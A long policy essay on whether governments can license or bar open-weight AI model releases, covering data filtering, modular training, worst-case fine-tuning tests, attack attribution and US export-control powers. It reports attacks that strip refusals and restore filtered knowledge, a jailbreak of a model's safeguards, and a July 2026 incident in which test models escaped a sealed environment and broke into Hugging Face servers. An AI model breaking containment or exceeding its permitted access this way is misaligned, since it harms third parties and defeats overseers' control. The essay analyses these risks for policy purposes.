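That is a big improvement on a very low baseline. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly a hundred dollars to rent. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for very little money. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training text. Their harmless dataset and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous equivalent would take rarer expertise. Those requirements could stop someone working alone, but $200,000 is a small sum for a government or a rich armed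 group. Once one team had published a retrained model, others could use it without paying to make their own.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models used it well. Circuit breaking, a second defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, stopped the models from using the supplied text. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

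O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model adds little. This argument is reasonable when a single paper states the answer plainly, but weaker when the task requires finding fifty papers and working out which of them are wrong. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model without knowledge of a subject can search the subject's literature as well as a model with that knowledge.

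Filtering seems to have a stronger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models that small can't do anything dangerous. When they removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

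Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning results are less encouraging. They compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. An attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the medical knowledge after word-by-word filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after whole-document filtering, the kind O'Brien and colleagues used. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in subject, model size and the defence they compare against. But the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may not carry over to other settings. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, relative to their original training.

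Developers might make models more resistant to fine-tuning by doing more than filtering the training data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary pretraining on filtered text with steps that pushed the model away from predicting medical text correctly. Their 1-billion-weight model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model protected only by filtering to reach the level of an unfiltered model.

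Filtering a model's training data can disappoint in practice. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Other researchers fine-tuned it on the missing genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Nobody knows how much better an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been, so the filter may still have helped.

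The other is gpt-oss, for which OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for hazardous biological material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that it did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. Because OpenAI halved the text from those datasets rather than removing it, the result is better evidence about mild filtering than about filtering in general. A regulator that asked only whether OpenAI had "filtered its data" would have been told yes and learned very little.

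### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

If a developer filters information about viruses out of the training data, no user can get it from the model, including vaccine researchers who would pay for it. The developer could train a second model that includes it, but frontier training runs are too expensive to repeat for each group of customers.

Modular training is meant to produce both versions from one run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a project of the research company AE Studio with Anthropic, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small groups of extra weights, called modules, to each layer of a model. Each module is for one risky subject. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. During training on general text, the method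 sometimes switches on a module at random so that the model's general abilities don't depend on which modules are present.

After training, the developer can delete any module. For an open-weight release, it would delete the risky modules and publish the rest. It could keep the complete model on its own servers for customers it had vetted.

In the main experiment, a model with 800 million weights had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as never training on it, and general performance barely changed. One training run achieved what would otherwise have taken five runs on filtered data.

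Modular training also copes better than filtering with labelling mistakes, which are inevitable when a developer has trillions of words to sort. Roland and colleagues removed the subject labels from half the training text. An ordinary filter missed the unlabelled risky documents, and the model ended up as good on the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training. A model with modular training and its modules deleted was only as good as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an earlier version of the method, which also outperformed filtering when some of the labels were wrong.

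There is much less evidence that the removal would last. Roland and colleagues gave their simulated attacker about half a million tokens of fine-tuning text, roughly 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect an attacker with more data or computing power to recover part of the knowledge. Even if the method works perfectly, the published model is only as safe as a filtered one, so an attacker could still give it the missing papers. The method also creates a new risk because the deleted module still exists. If it leaked, people could probably put it straight back into the published model, since the two were trained to work together.

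The removal looked stronger in larger models, up to the biggest one tested, with 5 billion weights, when each was compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. But in a post about the work, Roland and colleagues note that the bigger models were still better in absolute terms at the subjects they were supposed to lack. A regulator worried about an attack would care about the absolute level.

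In a July statement for Anthropic, Amodei cited modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. The company has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A regulator could also assume that safeguards will fail and measure what an attacker could do with the model without them. OpenAI took this approach in 2025 before it released gpt-oss.

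OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI took the role of an attacker with strong technical skills, suitable training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it further on biology and hacking with OpenAI's own methods. For biology, they used specialist datasets and gave the model a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles that hide a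 secret inside a deliberately vulnerable program.

The altered model improved a lot in biology. On all but one of the internal tests, it still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below High. It also fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was generally level with or slightly ahead of the best open models of the time, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On tests from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

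The extra training barely improved the model's hacking ability. Without hints, neither the original nor the altered model could complete any of the simulated network attacks. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached the High capability level in either field, and the company published the weights.

This is a good starting point for a licensing test, because a developer gets no credit for safeguards that an attacker can remove. It also measures both the model's absolute danger and its marginal risk. Tse and colleagues regard worst-case testing with hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before any open-weight release. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported doing it. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations, as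 Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI set its own standard and had no external oversight. A government could set the standard in law but would have trouble running the test itself, because OpenAI's result depended on some of the best training methods in the industry. If a less skilled government team tried and failed to make a model dangerous, the failure might reflect the team's limits more than the model's.

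Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which even their own attack may have fallen short:

- Their training data was fairly small and left out important skills. The hacking set, for instance, had no real-world examples of previously unknown flaws.
- They gave the model basic tools. Other researchers have had better results with software that splits a long attack into parts and keeps track of progress.
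- They did no further pretraining, so they never tried putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

OpenAI also didn't fine-tune the rival open models for harm, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's relative danger, which is safer than understating it.

A bigger problem for a licence is that the regulator tests the model once, while people can go on improving the published weights for years. By August, Z.AI had used the base model behind GLM-5.2 to make GLM-5.3, which was much better at hacking. A regulator that tested GLM-5.2 in June would have needed a team about as good as Z.AI's to foresee that improvement.

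Better tools could have a similar effect without any training. When gpt-oss failed at hacking, it was often because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches. These are general weaknesses on long tasks, and later software might make up for some of them.

### Why biology is easier to withhold than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents, but works badly for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to obey, which a model can pick up from almost anything. The specialist knowledge needed to make a pathogen more dangerous fits the first description fairly well. A developer can remove much of it and still have a model that writes, programs and teaches school biology.

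Hacking is much closer to ordinary programming. To attack a browser, a model has to read its code, work out how the parts interact and find a mistake. It needs the same abilities to help the browser's own engineers fix bugs. A developer could remove articles about famous attacks from the training data, but making the model bad at finding flaws would mean removing a great deal of ordinary code too, and few people would want the resulting model. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit skills so closely tied to useful ones.

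The modular experiment doesn't settle this. Its cybersecurity module learned from research papers on the subject, while the general training data still contained a large collection of ordinary code. Roland and colleagues showed that deleting the module made the model worse at predicting such papers. They did not test whether a larger model could still write an exploit after the same deletion, and I expect it would keep most of the programming skill it needed.

 

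The OpenAI study found a similar difference between biology and hacking. In biology, most of the altered model's gains came from removing its refusals and giving it a browser. In hacking, the original model had never refused the test tasks, and browsing rarely helped. The browser's value in biology is a problem for filtering, because a model with web access can look up some of what its developer left out of the training data.

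Even so, a partial safeguard may matter more in biology. Amodei worries that biology strongly favours attackers, since a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

### What a regulator could certify today

A regulator could certify that a named team, with a specified budget, tools and data, tried to make the model dangerous and did not get it past a fixed threshold by a certain date. It could not honestly certify that nobody else would succeed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

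It could also inspect how the developer filtered its data. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the results. A licence could require these details, and inspectors could compare the developer's account with its training records.

Inspectors would still not know how long the filtering would remain effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models as a key gap in the evidence. The largest model in the filtering and modular experiments had 6.9 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as GLM-5.2.

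A conditional licence could still be worth having for biology. The regulator could require strict filtering of the training data, then have skilled testers fine-tune the model and give it a browser and the documents the filter removed. It could set the limit on capability well below the level it considers dangerous, to leave room for later improvements. A model that passed would be harder to misuse than one released with refusals alone, at least for attackers without much money or expertise.

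For hacking, no known safeguard would give much force to a licence condition requiring safeguards to survive fine-tuning. The regulator could measure how well the model attacks computer systems after hostile fine-tuning and decide whether that is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer could make the model worse at programming or keep the weights private, so the licence would work as a ban on releasing the weights of models above the threshold.

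## What would an attack change?

A deadly attack could create the political support that a licensing law lacks today. Whether such a law would have stopped the attack, or would stop another, depends on which model the attackers used, and investigators may be unable to identify it.

### Tracing an attack to a model

When attackers use a closed model, the best evidence is on the provider's servers. The provider usually has their requests, the model's answers and some account details, and can search them for the victim's name or a piece of the attack code. In 2025 Anthropic found that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against 30 companies and government agencies. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the authorities.

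But somebody has to suspect the right provider. In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks on its own, had broken into its systems. The company had records of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but still couldn't identify the model. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the attacker might have used a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one.

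The models belonged to OpenAI, which didn't know either. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to check whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Two days later an internal alarm led OpenAI staff to a test in which models were behaving strangely. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files those models had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of the credentials after the breach. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies worked out what had happened by comparing records.

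If the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no provider has records of its use. The evidence is on that machine, in the model files, saved conversations and software settings. Police who seize it in time may learn which version the attacker used. But the attacker can delete or encrypt this evidence, and police rarely get hold of a foreign hacker's computer.

Investigators sometimes identify the model behind an attack by luck. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, did so for one hacking campaign because the attacker's agent mistakenly exposed the attacker's entire working folder to the internet while carrying out a command. From the logs in that folder, Unit 42 learned that the agent ran on DeepSeek, through DeepSeek's own online service. So even an attack with an open-weight model may leave records with a provider, although an American investigator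 would probably need China's help to get DeepSeek's records.

The same attacker accessed Claude and OpenAI's coding tool through a third-party service that made the activity harder to trace. OpenAI still flagged and disabled an account that it believes was linked to the campaign.

Without logs, investigators often have to guess which model an attacker used. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model that Chinese hackers had used, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. In one attack on a company's email system, it could determine only that the model was Chinese and probably DeepSeek. Code style is weak evidence, because a model distilled from Claude may write code much like Claude's.

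Analysts may also find it harder to work out which group was behind an attack. They link attacks partly through code that a group reuses, and AI makes it easy to write new code each time. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, expects linking attacks this way to get much harder if other groups copy a Chinese espionage group that is using AI to expand its collection of malware.

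The public record of AI-enabled attacks probably makes closed models look worse relative to open ones than they are. Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, and Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid this monitoring.

A bombing or a shooting may be easier to trace than a hack, since police often find the attacker's phone and laptop. A biological attack could take much longer to trace. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans. Congress tightened the rules for laboratories holding dangerous pathogens the following June, but the FBI took several more years to settle on its final suspect. He was a scientist at an army laboratory, so the law happened to fit the FBI's account of the crime. Lawmakers who restricted open-weight models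 before anyone had identified the model used in an attack would be relying on similar luck.

### Four versions of one attack

Suppose that in 2027 hackers use an AI agent to shut down the computers of a city's hospitals, and dozens of patients die. The value of a release limit depends on which model they used.

| Model used | Would a limit already in force have prevented the attack? | Would a limit passed afterwards prevent the next one? |
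|---|---|---|
| Closed model, misused through its service | No | Only if the next attackers would have switched to a new open model |
| Open model published in 2024 | Only if a regulator had foreseen the danger in 2024 | No, if the same model is enough |
| Open frontier model published three months earlier | Probably, if the law covered its developer and older models were too weak | Only if the next attack needs a stronger model |
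| Altered version of an open model | Only if a regulator had blocked the original | Only if the attackers need a model that nobody has published yet |

If the hackers used a **closed model**, a limit on publishing weights would have made no difference, because the model's weights were never published. The hackers might have posed as security testers, as a group called Slime22 did to get Claude Code's help inside a Taiwanese technology company, according to TeamT5 findings reported in a syndicated story on NDTV. The provider could ban the accounts and improve its safeguards.

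An attack that used a closed model would still be a warning about open models. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, puts them three to six months behind the closed frontier. Once they caught up, other hackers could repeat the attack with no provider watching. A government that acted within those months could keep the ability out of any open models that its law reached. Even if it was right to do so, it would struggle to explain to voters why it was restricting Llama after an attack that used ChatGPT.

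If the attack used an open model from 2024, the model's developer and any regulator would have tested it with that year's tools and probably found it too weak to attack a hospital by itself. Better tools and further fine-tuning could have changed that by 2027. Lawfare describes a hacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 only vague, unskilled instructions and let them work out the details. It judges that the hacker could now get the same level of automation from Qwen 3.6, an Alibaba model that runs on the user's own hardware. A new release limit would leave all such models in place, so hospitals would gain more from repairing their systems than from the limit.

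**A recent open frontier model.** A release limit fits this case best. A good licensing test might have kept the model private, although an American test would not have bound a developer in Beijing. If the model had stayed private, the hackers would have had to use the best older model, and the limit would have saved the patients only if the attack had failed with that model. A law passed after the attack could not stop the hackers from using the same weights against another city a month later, but it could keep the next, stronger model from being published and used against better-defended hospitals.

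The attacker might have used an altered version of an open model, which an anonymous group had stripped of its refusals, trained further on hacking and uploaded. If the law covered only frontier developers, there might be no violation. The original developer could argue that its model was safe and that the later training had made it dangerous. Investigators would need to establish which model the group had started from and how much the extra training had added. If a regulator had tested the original after hostile fine-tuning, it might have blocked the release. Extending the law to altered versions would not stop a gang that altered a model privately and never uploaded it.

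### The response to the Hugging Face hack

Models that OpenAI was testing carried out the July hack, with no outside attacker involved. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The models escaped an environment supposed to be sealed off from the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material for solving the test, and broke in. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

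An internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release did most of this, and a limit on open-weight releases could not have prevented any of it.

OpenAI could at least shut the model down. By 23 July it had stopped all known work with that family of models and restricted access to the weights. Six days later it had to shut down another saved version it had missed. If OpenAI could overlook a copy on its own systems, a government has little chance of finding every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

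The fastest response in Congress targeted closed models. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, the emergency shutdown bill that would do very little about open weights. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they cited the incident as an example.

The technology industry defended open weights the same week. The companies' letter came out on 24 July. Three days later, Nvidia and dozens of other companies announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, which would develop open AI tools for defending computer systems. Perrigo sees both as attempts to prevent a crackdown after the hack.

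That explains only part of the timing. Axios had reported the possible ban on Chinese models on 20 July, the day before OpenAI came forward. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which would have effectively required American companies to get a licence to use their models (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026)). The dispute over open weights was already under way, and the hack gave both sides new arguments.

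Hugging Face's response to the attack became an argument for open models. When its staff asked closed models to analyse the attack records, the providers' filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack code. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines. Perrigo reports Hugging Face as saying that it could detect the intrusion only by using an open model. The company's own disclosure makes a weaker claim, that a monitoring system raised the alarm and staff used GLM-5.2 for the later analysis. The company also wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

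A closed provider can fix part of this problem by giving known defenders special access, and OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for them. But this doesn't help a company that hasn't joined by the time it discovers a break-in, or one that can't send its stolen passwords to an outside provider.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

The evidence against open models became stronger in November, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the rise to attackers combining software built for authorised security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The software lets a model search for weaknesses and exploit them with little supervision. The resellers sell unauthorised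 access to models that run on a provider's servers.

Artex was the software that attracted the most attention. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that it has been public since July and uses commercial AI models. The FBI warned that some attackers using Artex went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. Martin cites *Politico*'s reporting that attackers used it against the European Commission in October, disrupting payroll and other staff systems for more than ten days. The Commission confirmed the attack but named neither the tool nor a model. "Commercial" could mean a closed model or an open one that a company hosts for a fee, so nobody outside the investigation can say whether a release limit would have been relevant.

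The NCSC's findings only weakly support such a limit. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Cheap open models help keep costs down, but an attacker who lost access to them could turn to a reseller.

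A limit on frontier models might also have missed the models that many hackers prefer. TeamT5 found that groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, though other causes may have contributed. The groups liked DeepSeek because it was cheap and fairly powerful and had weak safeguards. As of August, the firm had seen no incident involving Kimi K3, a more powerful open model that it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. A law aimed only at the most capable new releases would leave these groups with the tools they already use.

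### What governments had done by December

By early December there appeared to be no new binding limit on open-weight releases in the United States, Britain or the European Union. In the United States the hack and the autumn attacks had produced several proposals:

- In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care and let Washington block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports. It would also have overridden state AI laws.
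- The same month, Congress moved forward with a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)).
- By 4 December members of Congress had put forward the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

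Hashim and colleagues report that the White House also gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An audit alone would not block a release.

The industry remained opposed. On 2 December, as the stronger proposals were appearing, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they lower the cost of AI (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). After five months of incidents, politicians were more willing to propose binding rules but had not yet passed a limit on open releases.

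### Would deaths break the pattern?

Victims of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 lost data, money and time. An attack that killed hundreds of people would put far more pressure on a government, and governments have acted quickly after mass killings before. On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Six days later the government restricted sales of most semi-automatic weapons by executive order. Parliament passed a permanent ban on 10 April, with one vote against.

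Congress also already has detailed proposals to choose from, so it would not need to invent a licensing system in the weeks after an attack. The Democrats won a majority in November, and some of them want to go further than any release limit. Wilkins reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development to top the party's agenda "on day one". The July letter makes the industry look more united than it is. Anthropic opposes a ban but wants mandatory government testing for all sufficiently capable models.

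An attack can also fail to produce binding limits. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a bomb made largely from ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. Congress passed a counterterrorism law a year later, but it didn't order controls on sales of the fertiliser until 2007. The Department of Homeland Security proposed rules in 2011 and had not finished them a decade later. Like open-weight models, ammonium nitrate had many lawful users and an industry that depended on it.

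People would also disagree about what caused the deaths. If hackers shut down a hospital, the public could blame the hackers, the model's developer, the company that hosted it, or the hospital for neglecting its computers. Defenders of open weights would point to Hugging Face and argue that hospitals need open models to protect themselves. With poor evidence about which model the hackers used, each side could keep its preferred explanation.

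The Christchurch precedent is better evidence that a government can act quickly after an attack than that limits on open-weight models would work. New Zealand could buy back guns, and owners handed in about 56,000 by the end of the year. But a person who hands over a copy of a model may keep another, and thousands of other people may also have copies.

A mass-casualty attack would probably lead to some restriction on open models, but a well-designed limit on releases is much less likely. Pressure for a release limit would be greatest if investigators quickly found a recent American open-weight model on the attacker's computer. If they found a Chinese model, the easiest response would be to ban American companies from using Chinese models, which the administration was already considering. That would satisfy a demand for action, but attackers would keep their copies and American developers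 could still publish open models.

### Emergency measures and lasting law

In the first weeks, a government would look for measures that don't require a new law. It could ask hosting sites to remove the model and developers to postpone their next releases. It could also put a foreign developer on the Entity List or impose sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened against Chinese developers in July. After hundreds of deaths, large American companies would probably cooperate with a request even if the government lacked clear power to compel them.

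Most of these measures would target the model used in the attack, which is the one a government can do least about. A temporary pause on new frontier releases would be more useful. If the pause turned out to be unnecessary, developers could publish the weights a few months later, whereas a government can't reverse a dangerous release. The pause would also stop a developer from rushing out its weights before a permanent law took effect.

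A pause is a poor substitute for that law. Developers could challenge it in court or wait for it to end, and companies that had cooperated voluntarily would face pressure to resume releases once a competitor published a model. A lasting limit needs money, trained staff, and rules for which models it covers, who tests them, what counts as failure and how a developer can appeal. Those rules are hard to settle in a month, particularly when the attack draws attention to one kind of model and one kind of harm. After the hospital attack, for example, Congress might write a careful test for hacking and neglect biology, where safeguards in the training data are more promising and the possible death toll is higher.

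Temporary powers can also outlast the emergency. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set several of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made most of them permanent. Supporters of open weights could reasonably fear that a 90-day pause would become permanent too. Congress could reduce that risk by making the pause end automatically unless it enacted a full licensing law with a published test that a developer could pass.

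## Which US and EU powers could license or bar a release?

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights, but both governments have powers that come close. The US Commerce Department controls what American companies send abroad, and in June 2026 it used that authority to cut off two closed models worldwide within hours. The European Commission can tell a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. Neither power appears to have stopped an open-weight release. American export rules largely stop applying once a file is public, and the EU's rules largely don't apply until then.

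### Why published weights escape export control

The main American export law for commercial products is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It covers "dual-use" products, which are civilian but also have military or terrorist uses (Cremean, *AI Export Controls*, 2025). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items and decides who needs a licence to export them. It can also restrict unlisted American products if it has concerns about a particular buyer or use.

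These rules cover software and technical information as well as goods, but they have a large exclusion for published software. Under the regulation's official text, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software counts as published once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example by posting it on a public website. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 under a licence that lets anyone copy it, so an American who sends the weights to someone in another country needs no export licence from BIS.

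The exclusion has two exceptions, for some encryption software and for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use to make a gun. BIS treats posting such encryption software on a website that foreigners can reach as an export, unless the person posting it takes precautions against foreign access. BIS wrote these exceptions into its own regulation and could write a third for model weights.

A third exception would do little about models that are already public. In 2011 BIS stopped controlling some publicly available encryption software, reasoning that removing it from the rules would have no effect on export policy because anyone could download it without restriction (BIS 2011). The same reasoning applies to GLM-5.3 today, but not to a model that is still on its developer's servers.

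The regulation is least clear about the moment of publication. Suppose Meta finishes a model on Thursday and plans to post the weights on Friday. The export rules apply to the weights on Thursday because they are still unpublished. BIS could argue that Friday's upload needs a licence because it would send controlled technology to every country at once. Meta would answer that the exclusion exists to protect publishing. It could point out that the exclusion also covers datasets and algorithms submitted to a journal or conference in the hope of publication. It could add that BIS would hardly have needed a special rule for posting encryption software if posting ordinary software already required a licence. Meta seems to have the better reading, but no court appears to have decided the question for model weights.

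### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's BIS issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which put model weights on the export control list. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes this as the first export control on weights. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which *The Open Weight Paradox* says was about double what the most advanced models of the time had used.

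The Commerce Department's January 2025 export control on model weights applied only to closed models. A developer could publish its weights for everyone without a licence, but might need one to send the same weights privately to a single foreign company. The department exempted open-weight models because it judged that, as of early 2025, their benefits outweighed their risks. An attack would be an obvious reason to revisit that judgement.

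Open models also affected which closed models the rule covered. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that a closed model was exempt if its developer had trained it with less computing power than the most advanced published model. An open release trained with enough computing power would therefore have exempted many closed models. This made some sense, since restricting a closed model achieves little when foreigners can download one that took more computing power to train.

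Under the rule, BIS also claimed authority over weights that a foreign company produced in a data centre using controlled American chips, and over fine-tuned or compressed versions of those weights. Without the exclusion for published models, Mistral might have needed US permission to publish a large enough model trained in France on Nvidia chips.

None of this took effect, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS told enforcement officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). As of June 2026, the control list still had no entry for model weights.

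### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Despite that gap, the Commerce Department acted against a model a year later. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most powerful model, and Fable 5 was essentially the same model with added safeguards for public use. On 12 June 2026, the department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The government suddenly lifted the ban after several weeks, according to CEPA, a think tank.

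The two sides disagreed about whether there had been an emergency. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could find. In a statement quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic*, the company said that applying that standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability.

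The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could act quickly by sending an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS can use such a letter to tell one company, confidentially, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS doesn't have to consult the public or publish a standard. BIS has already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

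The legal basis for this letter was weak. BIS cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but its order covered all foreigners. It also had to treat the use of a model as an export. Fable's users receive answers but never see the weights or code, and BIS had previously classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made this argument. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover such use.

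Weights are an easier case for the government because anyone who downloads them has the technology itself. Rozenshtein calls them "the cleanest fit" for export control. An "is informed" letter from BIS to Meta shortly before publication would avoid the largest problem with the Fable order but still face Meta's argument about the exclusion for published software. Even a few days after publication, the same letter could do little more than make Meta take down its own page. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

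BIS may not know about a planned release in time to send a letter the day before, because American developers have no general duty to tell it that they are about to publish weights. After an attack, however, BIS could write to every American company known to be training a large model, since there are few of them.

### A testing programme that leaves out open models

Ten days before the Fable letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 to address catastrophic risks from AI. It led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews advanced models for cybersecurity risks. As of mid-October, the administration had still not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

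Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported on 5 August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the policy would not apply to open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it. MacCarthy thinks the exemption covers American open models, such as those from Meta and the start-up Reflection AI, as well as Chinese ones, and attributes it partly to lobbying led by Nvidia. Dahlkamp and colleagues observed that open models did not yet match the best American models. Nine days after their article, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which it considered dangerous enough to delay releasing.

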